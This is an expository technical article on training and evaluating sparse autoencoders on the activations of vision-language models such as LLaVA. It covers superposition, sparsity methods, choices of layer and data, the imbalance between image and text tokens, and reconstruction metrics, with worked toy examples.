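# Sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of vision-language models

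## What vision-language models and sparse autoencoders are

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. In LLaVA, an open model from 2023, an image encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, and a language model processes those vectors together with the user's question. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate two-layer network trained on the vectors inside such a model. It rebuilds each vector from a few entries in a large dictionary, and people can name what many of the entries represent, such as dogs, train tracks or the Golden Gate Bridge.

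Sparse autoencoders are used to read a model's internal state. At each point in its processing, a vision-language model (VLM) holds lists of thousands of numbers, and a single number means little by itself. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, first used sparse autoencoders on text-only language models and later on VLMs, where images and text pass through the same layers.

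### One image and one question through LLaVA

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first LLaVA, a vision-language model with three parts. CLIP is an image encoder that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions, Vicuna is a chat model descended from Meta's LLaMA, and a projector connects the two. Six months later, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented LLaVA-1.5, which takes larger images and has a better projector. For example, a user might give LLaVA-1.5 a photo of a dog on a lawn and ask, "What animal is this?"

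CLIP receives the photo at 336 × 336 pixels and cuts it into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 square patches, each 14 pixels wide. Its 24 layers produce one vector for each patch. The projector converts each one to the length of the vectors that the language model uses for pieces of words, which is 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version. The projector in the first LLaVA was a single matrix multiplication. LLaVA-1.5 uses two, with a nonlinear function in between.

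Meanwhile, the language model looks up a vector for each piece of the question. The program joins the image and text vectors into one sequence, which holds 576 image tokens (positions with a projected patch) and a handful of text tokens (positions with a piece of text). LLaVA-NeXT, a successor, encodes several views of the same picture and so uses more image tokens, up to 2,880 according to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026).

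The joined sequence enters Vicuna, a transformer with 32 layers. In each layer, an attention step copies information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP step (a small network of neurons) transforms each position separately. Because information flows only forward, if the image precedes the question, the vectors at the image tokens are the same whatever the user asks, while the text tokens after them can receive information about the image. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, appends the token it selects, and runs again until the answer, "A dog", is complete.

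How the developers trained these parts affects what a dictionary later finds. Liu and colleagues first froze CLIP and Vicuna and trained only the projector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, so that Vicuna, which had only processed text, could use patch vectors as input. They then trained the projector and Vicuna together on conversations about images, keeping CLIP frozen. The language layers of a LLaVA model therefore began as the layers of a text-only model, the VLM's base language model, and later training adapted them to images.

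### The residual stream, and why neurons mix meanings

Each token position has one vector that passes from layer to layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding or, for an image token, as the projector's output. Each layer applies a linear map to the vector, computes something from the result, and adds its output back. After layer 12, the vector is the sum of the starting embedding and the outputs of layers 1 to 12, so a dictionary trained at that point has to describe the combined contributions of all 12 layers.

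The individual coordinates of this vector have no special status. Rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's outputs unchanged. In the MLP steps, however, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives a neuron some reason to line up with one concept, though often it does not. *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neuron in Inception v1, an image classifier, that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

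The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training tiny networks to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When all the concepts were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

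Packing concepts together this way makes them interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so one concept at strength 1 looks like its neighbour at strength 0.31. Rare concepts seldom occur together, which limits the harm, and a nonlinear step can filter out most of the false signal. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so spaces with thousands of dimensions have far more room. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

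### The dictionary as two equations

If concepts are overlapping directions and only a few are present at a time, then one can try to recover the directions by looking for a large set of vectors, a few of which suffice to rebuild any given activation. A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps. Write $x$ for the residual-stream vector at one token. The encoder computes an activation for each feature $i$:

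$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a learned list of weights, $b_i$ a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then adds up the active features:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a constant that the decoder always adds. Each feature therefore has a detector ($w_i$ and $b_i$) and a direction ($d_i$). The VLM's weights stay fixed while the autoencoder trains.

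As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the residual stream had four dimensions and the dictionary had six features, with these names. To keep the arithmetic short, each detector uses its decoder direction as weights and an offset of −1, and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is zero. The token is an image patch where the dog's legs meet the grass, and its activation is $x = (3.0,\ 0.8,\ 1.0,\ 1.0)$.

| Feature | Decoder direction | Dot product with x | Activation after offset and ReLU |
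|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| ball | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 0 |
| car | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 0 |
| handwriting | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 0 |
| grass | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| night | (½, ½, −½, −½) | 0.9 | 0 |

Two features are active, so the reconstruction is 2.0 times the dog direction plus 1.9 times the grass direction, or (2.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95). Subtracting it from $x$ leaves an error of (0.05, −0.15, 0.05, 0.05). The squares of the error's entries sum to 0.03, against 11.64 for $x$, so the two features account for nearly all of the vector. Dictionaries trained on real models leave a much larger error relative to the activation.

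The example also shows superposition. Four dimensions allow only four mutually perpendicular directions, so the six features must overlap. The second coordinate of $x$ is 0.8 because of the grass feature, even though the patch contains no ball. It would therefore be a mistake to treat that coordinate as a ball detector. The offset of −1 keeps the ball feature inactive.

### Three ways to force sparsity

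If the network were trained only to reconstruct $x$, its dictionary would not be interpretable. It has more features than dimensions, so it could reconstruct $x$ perfectly using hundreds of features at once. Training must also encourage the network to use few features at a time, and researchers do this in three ways.

The oldest of these is an L1 penalty, a charge on the total amount of activation. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used it for the dictionaries that Anthropic built on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, with this loss:

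$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the squared error, the second is the penalty, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because otherwise the network could make the penalty almost zero by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate. In the toy example with $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.03 + 0.1 × (2.0 + 1.9) = 0.42. Because the penalty grows with a feature's strength, it also makes active features come out a little too weak. For a single active feature of true strength $a$, the loss is smallest at $a - \lambda/2$.

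TopK removes the penalty. The encoder computes all activations, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the others to zero. Zhang and colleagues use this rule inside LLaVA-NeXT. Suppose the next patch in the toy example has $x = (3.0,\ 1.2,\ 1.0,\ 1.0)$. The encoder now gives dog 2.0, grass 2.1, ball 0.2 and night 0.1. Keeping all four leaves a squared error of 0.02. With $k = 2$, only dog and grass remain, and dropping the two spurious entries raises the error only slightly, to 0.03. TopK also lets the designer directly set how many features each token may use (the average number of active features per token is the L0). But a patch of plain sky gets the same limit as a patch crowded with objects.

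JumpReLU, which the 2024 paper *Jumping Ahead* applied to sparse autoencoders, gives each feature its own threshold. Activations below the threshold become zero, and those above it pass through unchanged. A threshold of 0.5 would remove the ball and night entries from the second patch and leave dog and grass untouched. If the patch contained a third object, its feature could fire too. Training penalizes the number of active features. Because that number does not change smoothly, an approximation is needed to get a usable gradient. Similarly, Templeton and colleagues note that rounding small activations to zero in their L1 dictionaries made features more specific without substantially increasing the error.

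The evidence that sparse autoencoder features improve on individual neurons differs between text and images. For 82% of the features they checked in Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found no neuron in any earlier layer whose activity had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature's. Randomly chosen features were also clearly easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) had people grade features and neurons in LLaVA-NeXT, and the features scored only slightly higher. Their sample was small, but the result suggests that features improve on neurons less for images than for text.

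### Why a dictionary on CLIP is a different object

Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on the vision side of these models. *SAVERA* (2026) surveys several examples, including PatchSAE, which identifies fine-grained visual concepts, and work by Pach and colleagues, who changed the text a multimodal language model produced by altering features in the image encoder. Their paper's title mentions "vision-language models", so readers could easily mistake it for work on the language layers.

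CLIP produces one global embedding for the whole image and a vector for each patch, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes. A sparse autoencoder trained on the global embedding gives one list of features per image, which can show that a dog is present but not where it is. LLaVA-1.5 passes the 576 patch vectors, not the global embedding, through its projector to the language model. A sparse autoencoder trained on those patch vectors describes the projector's input, but not the projector's output or anything the language model computes afterwards.

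CLIP's training also pulls a picture and its caption towards the same point in its embedding space. LLaVA's language layers are trained only to produce the right words in the answer, so if a picture of a dog and the word "dog" activate the same feature there, the model has learned to represent them similarly without being directly trained to. The language layers also hold information that CLIP never receives, such as the user's question and the answer so far.

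### What the image side adds

Templeton and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet only on text, but its features also fired on relevant images. Claude's weights are not public. Rajaram and colleagues examined whether the same holds in open models by training on images and text from LLaVA-NeXT.

One dictionary may not work for both image and text tokens. Image tokens start out from the projector and text tokens from a table of word embeddings, and a dictionary trained only on text has not been trained to reconstruct image tokens. A dictionary trained on both has to represent them with a fixed number of entries. With 576 image tokens for every short question, images would have most of the influence on those entries unless the designer rebalances the training data.

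A dictionary may have one feature or two for the same concept. If the language model represents the word "dog" along the same direction as a dog in a photo, the toy dictionary's first feature covers both. Otherwise, the dictionary needs a second dog feature. But two features do not prove that the model keeps two separate representations, because the L1 penalty can favour a separate picture feature even when the model has a common dog direction. Suppose a pictured dog is the sum of a general dog direction and a perpendicular direction common to all pictures, each at strength 1. Using two features would add 2 units of L1 penalty, while a single "dog in a picture" feature pointing along the sum would add only 1.41. A count of features shared between images and text therefore depends on the training method as well as on the model.

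Features are also harder to label in a VLM than in a text model. The method for text features is well established. For example, *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) collected the 16 passages that most strongly activated each of 36,864 features in a small text model and had GPT5-mini write a description from them. Labelling a feature that activates on patches of a photo requires an explainer that can process images. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a large VLM has hundreds of thousands of distinct concepts, too many to label by hand, so they used a larger VLM, LLaVA-OV-72B. They showed it the images that most strongly activated each feature, with everything but the active patches blacked out.

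## Choosing the layer, tokens and training data

Before training a sparse autoencoder, researchers have to choose a VLM, a layer, the token positions that count in the loss, the training data, the dictionary width, the number of active features and the initial weights. Changing any of these later means retraining. Four groups have described their choices for the language layers in detail, and they agree on little except that the autoencoder should be trained on the output of a whole layer.

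Their aims account for some of the differences. Zhang and colleagues wanted one large dictionary whose features another model could label. Rajaram and colleagues wanted to follow image representations from layer to layer. Lou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SAE-V*, wanted features that would help them select good training data for a VLM. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, used a method they call MMDiff to look for the features that change when a language model learns to take images as input.

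| | Zhang and colleagues | Rajaram and colleagues | Lou and colleagues | Batra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | LLaVA-NeXT-8B | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-7B; Chameleon-7B and Anole-7B | LLaVA-MORE; PaliGemma 2; InternVL3.5-2B |
| Base language model | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 7B | Mistral 7B (for LLaVA-NeXT) | Llama 3.1 8B; Gemma 2 2B; Qwen3 1.7B |
| Layer | 25 | 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 | 16; 8 for Chameleon and Anole | every layer |
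| Tokens in the loss | image and text | random sample of image and text | image and text | text only, image only, or both |
| Data | 779,000 instruction samples | 1.2 million captioned images (ShareGPT4V) | 100,000 samples of web documents with images (Obelics) | 50,000 image-question pairs (VQAv2) |
| Features per dictionary | 131,072 | about 32,000 | 65,536; 131,072 for Chameleon and Anole | 32,768; 16,384; 32,768 |
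| Sparsity rule | TopK | L1 penalty | L1 penalty | TopK; JumpReLU for PaliGemma 2 |
| Active features per token | 256 | 5 | 192.5; 50.1 for Chameleon and Anole | 50 |
| Starting point | new dictionary | new dictionary | new dictionary | text-only dictionary of the base language model |

### Model and layer

Training needs the model's internal activations, so its weights have to be public. The choice of model then depends on what the dictionary is for. Batra and colleagues needed VLMs whose base language models already had public dictionaries, so they chose ones built on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Lou and colleagues added Chameleon to test whether their method would work on a different architecture. Chameleon has no projector and instead converts a picture into codes from a fixed image vocabulary, much as a text model splits a sentence into word pieces.

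The choice of model also determines whether a feature's activations can be traced to parts of the image. In LLaVA, they can be traced to individual patches. InstructBLIP, another VLM, compresses each image into 32 tokens that do not correspond to patches. Zhang and colleagues trained a dictionary on InstructBLIP too, but they could not check the active positions against image regions the way they had for LLaVA-NeXT.

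The most useful evidence for choosing a layer comes from two experiments by Rajaram and colleagues. In one, they set the residual stream to zero at every image token of a given layer and had GPT-4o mini grade the coherence of the description that LLaVA-NeXT then wrote. Zeroing an early layer severely reduced coherence, while zeroing any layer after the 12th made almost no difference. In the other, they added a vector for a different kind of object at the image tokens. Adding a "pizza" vector for a photo of hay bales, for example, made the model describe a picnic. Adding the same vector had less effect in deeper layers.

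Both results suggest that the text tokens have received most of the information they use from the image tokens by about the middle of the network. The zeroing result is weaker evidence, because the coherence grade measures whether the text is well formed, not whether it describes the picture correctly. Even so, a dictionary meant to change how the model interprets an image by editing the image tokens should be trained on early or middle layers.

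A dictionary meant for interpreting activations needs a separate choice of layer. Zhang and colleagues trained three more dictionaries, at layers 8, 25 and 32 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, and measured how well the active patches of 100 features overlapped with the things named in their labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.30, 0.31 and 0.40, against 0.005 for a random baseline. With only 100 features, the difference between 0.30 and 0.31 is too small to interpret. Layer 32 scored highest, but it is the last layer, so no later layer can copy anything from its image tokens, and the model computes its next word from the final position alone. Features at those image tokens may therefore be easy to name and still have no influence on the answer.

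Layer 25, where the group trained its main dictionary, is also well past the point at which zeroing the image tokens stopped mattering in the Vicuna-based model. Lou and colleagues used layer 16, halfway through the model, for LLaVA-NeXT. Batra and colleagues instead trained a dictionary on every layer, which produced 32 dictionaries with about a million features for LLaVA-MORE and 26 dictionaries with 426,000 features for PaliGemma 2. In LLaVA-MORE, the features that multimodal training had altered were most common in the middle layers.

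### Image tokens crowd out text tokens

If LLaVA-1.5 processes pictures with 150-token captions, each pair contributes 576 image tokens and 150 text tokens, so image tokens make up 79% of a uniform sample. LLaVA-NeXT's high-resolution mode, AnyRes, encodes an overview of the picture and up to four enlarged tiles. At its maximum of 2,880 image tokens, the image share rises to 95% with the same captions. Zhang and colleagues kept this mode on throughout training. Short texts also raise the image share. With a VQAv2 question that takes up 30 tokens including its formatting, image tokens make up 95% of the sample even without the extra tiles.

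The training loss is an average over tokens, so this share acts as a weight. With $p$ for the share of image tokens, and $E_{\mathrm{img}}$ and $E_{\mathrm{txt}}$ for the average squared errors on the two kinds of token, the reconstruction part of the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}} = p\,E_{\mathrm{img}} + (1-p)\,E_{\mathrm{txt}}$$

A free dictionary entry could represent either an image concept that occurs on one in a thousand image tokens or a text concept that occurs on one in a thousand text tokens. If both remove the same amount of error per occurrence, the image concept lowers the loss 3.8 times as much as the text concept when 79% of the training tokens are image tokens, and 19 times as much when 95% are. The autoencoder will therefore learn increasingly fine varieties of grass and sky long before it learns a moderately rare concept that appears only in text.

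The constant $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ that the decoder always adds has the same problem. The best single constant for a sample is its average, which lies close to the average image token when 95% of the tokens are image tokens. If text tokens cluster somewhere else, the dictionary has to use active features on every text token to make up the difference, and a reader will learn little from those features except that the token is text.

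The simplest correction is to sample fewer image tokens. Keeping all 150 caption tokens and drawing 150 image tokens at random uses 26% of the image positions at 576, and 5% at 2,880. This loses little information, because neighbouring patches of a lawn, for example, are nearly identical. Rajaram and colleagues call balancing imperative and sample tokens of both kinds at random, but their training description does not give the ratio. Balancing can also be limited by the supply of text. If their 1.2 million captions average 150 tokens, they contain 180 million text tokens, and an even split of their 1.5 billion training tokens would use every caption about four times.

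A designer could instead keep every token and multiply the error on text tokens by 3.8, or by 19 to give text and image tokens equal weight in the loss. The training signal then becomes noisier because it depends heavily on the few text tokens in each batch.

The imbalance is milder for dictionaries trained on CLIP embeddings, because CLIP represents each picture as one vector. Text embeddings can even outnumber image embeddings, as in the image collection MS COCO, which has several captions per picture. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) equalised the numbers of image and text embeddings before training.

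Batra and colleagues run the VLM on the full sequence, image included, and use a mask to count the reconstruction error only at chosen positions. The projected patches always come first in the sequence, so it is easy to find where they end. One mask keeps all positions, another only the image tokens, and a third only the text tokens. They call a dictionary trained with the third mask "text-only", but "text-position" would be clearer, since every run contained an image. Its features can still reflect what the text tokens have taken from the image, but it isn't trained to reconstruct the patches themselves. The group preferred this dictionary for comparisons with the base language model, where its features stayed closest to the original ones.

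### Data and its format

Kissane and colleagues, cited by Rajaram and colleagues, found that the features a sparse autoencoder learns depend heavily on its training dataset. The autoencoder can only learn concepts that its training data evoke in the model, so the choice of data partly determines which concepts researchers will later find.

Sparse autoencoders for text-only models are usually trained on ordinary documents. Zhang and colleagues instead gave every sample an image, a user's request and an answer, in exactly the format the developers had used to fine-tune LLaVA-NeXT. People use a VLM like this one through conversations, so its input contains markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. A dictionary trained on plain documents has not been trained to reconstruct the activations at those positions. Instruction data also cover varied tasks, such as describing a scene or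 answering a question about it.

Captions are narrower training data. Those in ShareGPT4V are long and detailed, so they are a good source of text that matches the image. But when Rajaram and colleagues replaced the activations at all tokens with reconstructions from their caption-trained dictionary, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about images fell to near chance. They attribute the drop to the difference between captions with simple instructions and complex exam-style questions. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because they did not train a second dictionary on questions.

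Lou and colleagues sampled from Obelics, a VLM pretraining dataset of documents in which images and text alternate. Its text is more varied than captions, which suits a dictionary that should also work on the base language model. But it contains few exchanges between a user and an assistant, and its images are often only loosely related to the surrounding text.

Batra and colleagues used 50,000 pairs of pictures and short questions from VQAv2. At 30 tokens each, the pairs provide 1.5 million text positions. That would be little data for training a new dictionary, but it is enough here because they start from one already trained on text.

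### Width and sparsity

A wider dictionary can split a general feature into specific ones, for example a dog feature into features for heads, legs and particular breeds. Zhang and colleagues wanted this splitting, so they chose 131,072 features, 32 times the number of dimensions in the residual stream. Doubling that width did not reduce the loss.

Lou and colleagues also tried several widths and found that only around 30,000 features ever became active during training. That is less than half of their dictionary for LLaVA-NeXT and less than a quarter of those for Chameleon and Anole. One cause may be that 100,000 samples do not contain enough distinct concepts to fill the rest. Another is the known problem that a feature whose activation is zero on every token receives no gradient through the ReLU, so ordinary training cannot revive it.

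Researchers call these dead features. Zhang and colleagues trained their dictionary with an extra loss term meant to prevent them, taken from OpenAI's work on TopK autoencoders, so dead features are a less likely explanation for the failure of the doubled width. The cap of 256 active features per token and the training data didn't change, so either could have been the limit. Both groups' results show how many dictionary entries an autoencoder could use with this amount of data and this kind of training, not how many visual concepts a VLM has.

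Unused features still take up memory. With 131,072 features and 4,096 dimensions, the encoder and decoder together have 1.07 billion weights, about an eighth as many as the language model itself. At four bytes each, the weights take up 4.3 GB, and the Adam optimiser needs another 8.6 GB because it keeps two running averages per weight. For a model of this size, 32,000 to 65,000 features seem a reasonable first attempt, with a wider autoencoder only if there are enough extra training tokens to make use of the added features.

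The number of active features varies even more, from 5 per token to 256. Zhang and colleagues set $k = 256$ to be similar to the number of active features in Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. Over the 576 patches of one picture, that allows 147,456 feature activations, while an average of 5 gives 2,880. A person can read five labels for a patch and get an idea of what the model represents there, but 256 are too many to read, and many of the weaker ones will be small corrections rather than things in the picture. However, using only five features leaves more of the vector in the error term, which nobody can interpret. Most of the other recipes use between 40 and 64 active features per token.

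With an L1 penalty, the designer cannot set the number of active features directly and has to find a suitable penalty weight $\lambda$ by trial. Values from another paper are a poor guide. Rajaram and colleagues used $\lambda = 5$ on a LLaVA-NeXT model and got 5 active features. Lou and colleagues, using another LLaVA-NeXT model, list an "LR coefficient" of 5, which may be their penalty weight. If so, the same value gave them 192.5 active features. In *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026), a dictionary on Qwen-VL-Chat with $\lambda = 0.05$ had about 40. One reason for such differences is the scale of the activations. If every activation doubles, the squared error quadruples but the penalty only doubles, so the same $\lambda$ counts half as much relative to the error.

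The penalty also needs to increase gradually so that features have time to form before it pushes weak ones to zero. Rajaram and colleagues raise $\lambda$ from zero to its full value over the first 5% of training.

### Starting weights and cost

A warm start begins training from an existing dictionary's weights, so the new dictionary inherits the old one's width, layer and usually its sparsity rule. Batra and colleagues started from Llama Scope, Gemma Scope and Qwen Scope, three public collections of text-only dictionaries for the base language models. Their PaliGemma 2 dictionaries therefore use JumpReLU, while those for the other two models use TopK.

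The main advantage of warm starting is that features keep their index in the dictionary. Entry 15,870 should be a version of the same feature before and after training, so one can measure how far it has moved. A random start gives no such correspondence. Warm starting also needs much less data. Randomly initialised dictionaries, trained as a control on the same VQAv2 activations, reconstructed worst of all the variants.

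That comparison applies to small training sets. At 576 image tokens per picture, its 50,000 pairs provide about 30 million tokens. Lou and colleagues trained on 123 million (30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens), and Rajaram and colleagues on 1.5 billion, 50 times as many as in the comparison. With that much data, a new dictionary might catch up, and it would not have to fit image concepts into entries formed around text.

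Two groups report their hardware. Lou and colleagues trained on eight A800 GPUs. Batra and colleagues used eight A100s with 80 GB of memory each and ran one job per layer, with several jobs running at once. They used batches of 32 samples for LLaVA-MORE but only 8 for PaliGemma 2 because of memory limits.

Storage can also be a constraint. Batra and colleagues saved activations before training on them. For LLaVA-MORE, 28.8 million image tokens with 4,096 two-byte numbers each would take 236 GB for one layer and 7.5 TB for all 32. At the same size per token, 1.5 billion tokens would take about 12 TB per layer. Larger runs therefore usually compute activations as they go and keep a shuffled buffer of recent ones, so that a batch does not consist of patches from one or two photos. Lou and colleagues could buffer only half as many batches for LLaVA-NeXT as for Chameleon, because processing images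 in LLaVA-NeXT took more GPU memory.

### Recipes for newer models

The 2026 recipes for Qwen and Gemma models mostly use middle or later layers. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains its dictionary on layer 21 of the 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B, chosen to represent layers 18 to 23. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) trains its Gemma 4 E2B dictionaries on layer 26 of 35. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* uses layer 16, based on the hypothesis that abstraction peaks in the middle of the network.

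A larger departure is that the Gemma 4 dictionaries train only on image tokens, and the model receives the picture with no text prompt. With the image first in the sequence, omitting the prompt loses nothing, since later text cannot affect the image tokens. Training only on image tokens also removes the imbalance problem. However, the dictionary never has to reconstruct a text token, so it is poorly suited to testing whether images and text use the same features.

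These dictionaries are small compared with those in the four earlier recipes, with 6,144 features for a residual stream of 1,536 dimensions and $k = 64$. The researchers trained them for ten epochs on 50,000 images, which at 280 tokens per image gives 14 million distinct vectors. They trained each dictionary with three random seeds, so findings can be checked across runs.

Gemma 4 varies the shape of its patch grid from image to image, up to a limit of 280 tokens. To get the same 14 × 20 grid every time, the researchers resized each image to cover a canvas of 960 × 672 pixels and cropped the excess. The Qwen3-VL recipe resizes every image to 336 × 336 with grey padding, which gives a 24 × 24 grid. A fixed grid makes it easy to trace a feature back to a place in the image, but it doesn't show how well the dictionary works on the shapes and resolutions that users actually upload. The Qwen3-VL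 dictionary was also trained on synthetic data, which lets the researchers control what each example contains but limits the concepts the dictionary can learn.

Some dictionaries for newer VLMs are trained on the image encoder instead of the language layers. *SAE++* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3. Only its LLaVA-1.5-13B dictionary is trained on the language model, at layer 39 of 40. That is the last layer or the one before it, depending on whether the count starts at zero or one, and image tokens have little or no influence left there.

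### Dictionaries to download

Researchers can skip training if a published dictionary fits their question. Zhang and colleagues have put one for LLaVA-NeXT-8B on Hugging Face, with 131,072 features, 256 of them active per token. Lou and colleagues said they would release their code and trained dictionaries under a non-commercial licence. The text-only dictionaries that Batra and colleagues started from are also public, so others can repeat the warm start on a VLM with the same base language model.

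Anyone who downloads a dictionary should check the exact model and layer it came from. Rajaram and colleagues use the name "LLaVA-NeXT-7B" for a model fine-tuned from Vicuna, while Lou and colleagues use it for one fine-tuned from Mistral. Both models have a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so a dictionary trained on one would load and run on the other without an error, but its features would be meaningless.

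## Checking that the dictionary reproduces the model's activations

A dictionary is useful for interpreting a VLM only if its reconstructions keep the information that the model uses. Researchers check this by comparing each reconstruction with the original vector, and by putting the reconstructions into the model to see how much its output gets worse. A dictionary can pass one check and fail the other, or pass for image tokens and fail for text tokens.

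### Error and sparsity

The usual measure of error is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a sample of tokens, and $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation in that sample. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than always outputting the mean. Some papers report one minus the FVU and call it variance explained. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance, which is an FVU of at most 0.35.

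The two dog-and-grass patches from the toy example show why the FVU's denominator matters. Their activations were (3.0, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0) and (3.0, 1.2, 1.0, 1.0), and with two active features the toy dictionary left a squared error of 0.03 on each. That is small compared with their squared lengths of about 12, but each patch's squared distance from their mean, (3, 1, 1, 1), is only 0.04. The FVU is therefore 0.03 / 0.04 = 0.75. The dictionary reproduces what the patches have in common but misses most of the difference between them.

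In a VLM, pooling image and text tokens can make the FVU misleadingly low, because the two types may have very different means. Suppose activations were single numbers, with two image tokens at 9 and 11 and two text tokens at −1 and 1. A dictionary with one feature for "image token" and one for "text token" could output 10 for both image tokens and 0 for both text tokens. Its squared error is 1 on every token, and the variance around the pooled mean of 5 is 26, so the pooled FVU is about 0.04. Computed separately, the FVU is 1 for each type, because the dictionary has captured only the token's type.

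The imbalance between image and text tokens adds to the problem. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists 31.6 million training tokens for its LLaVA-MORE dictionaries, of which 28.4 million are image tokens. If both types have the same average error, doubling the error on text tokens raises the pooled error by only 10%.

Any FVU should be reported with L0, the average number of active features per token, because using more features makes reconstruction easier. Without the TopK limit, the first toy patch activates two features and the second activates four, so L0 is 3. L0 can also hide a difference between token types. If 576 image tokens use 4 features each and 30 text tokens use 24 each, L0 is 5.0. With TopK, every token normally uses exactly $k$ features, so the difference between token types appears in the reconstruction error instead.

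A dictionary can score well on both sparsity and reconstruction error without having useful features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature per token, by having a separate entry for every possible activation. Such a dictionary would not show how the model organises concepts. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders on language models, therefore treats the trade-off between sparsity and error as "necessary but not sufficient" for judging a dictionary.

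### Splicing and loss recovered

A reconstruction error that is small by FVU can still fall on a direction that the model depends on. Researchers test for this by splicing. They run the model up to the layer where they trained the dictionary, replace the activation $x$ at chosen tokens with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and let the remaining layers run as usual. Any change in the output comes from the reconstruction error.

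The standard score is based on the model's cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(probability) for the tokens that actually come next in a text. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines loss recovered in a form equivalent to this:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_{\mathrm{zero}} - H_{\mathrm{splice}}}{H_{\mathrm{zero}} - H_{\mathrm{orig}}}$$

$H_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the loss of the original model, $H_{\mathrm{splice}}$ is the loss when the dictionary's reconstructions replace the activations, and $H_{\mathrm{zero}}$ is the loss when the activations are set to zero. A perfect dictionary scores 100%, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%. For example, if the three losses are 2.0, 2.5 and 12.0, loss recovered is (12.0 − 2.5) / (12.0 − 2.0) = 95%.

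The percentage of loss recovered can make a reconstruction look better than it is. An increase in loss from 2.0 to 2.5 lowers the typical probability of the correct next token from 14% to 8%. The percentage is still high because the baseline is the model with its residual stream set to zero, which performs so badly that almost any reconstruction improves on it. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 that recovered 98.2% of the loss, yet GPT-4 with the reconstructions spliced in had a loss that a language model could reach with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Reporting the raw losses next to the percentage avoids this problem.

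### From captions to exam questions

Rajaram and colleagues ran both kinds of splicing test on the dictionaries they trained on LLaVA-NeXT. First, they measured loss recovered with reconstructions spliced in at the text tokens, the image tokens or all tokens, using held-out captioned images from ShareGPT4V, the source of their training data. The scores were fairly competitive with those of dictionaries for text-only models, although the baseline was again zero ablation.

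They then tested LLaVA-NeXT on three sets of questions about images. MMMU consists of exam-style questions from many academic subjects, MMMU-Pro is a harder version of it, and A-OKVQA asks about everyday pictures in ways that require general knowledge. The model lost a little accuracy when reconstructions replaced its activations at the image tokens only. When they replaced its activations at all tokens, its responses became incoherent and its accuracy fell to near chance, as described earlier.

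Rajaram and colleagues blame the switch from captions to exam-style questions. A dictionary trained on few activations from answer options or exam vocabulary may indeed lack good features for them.

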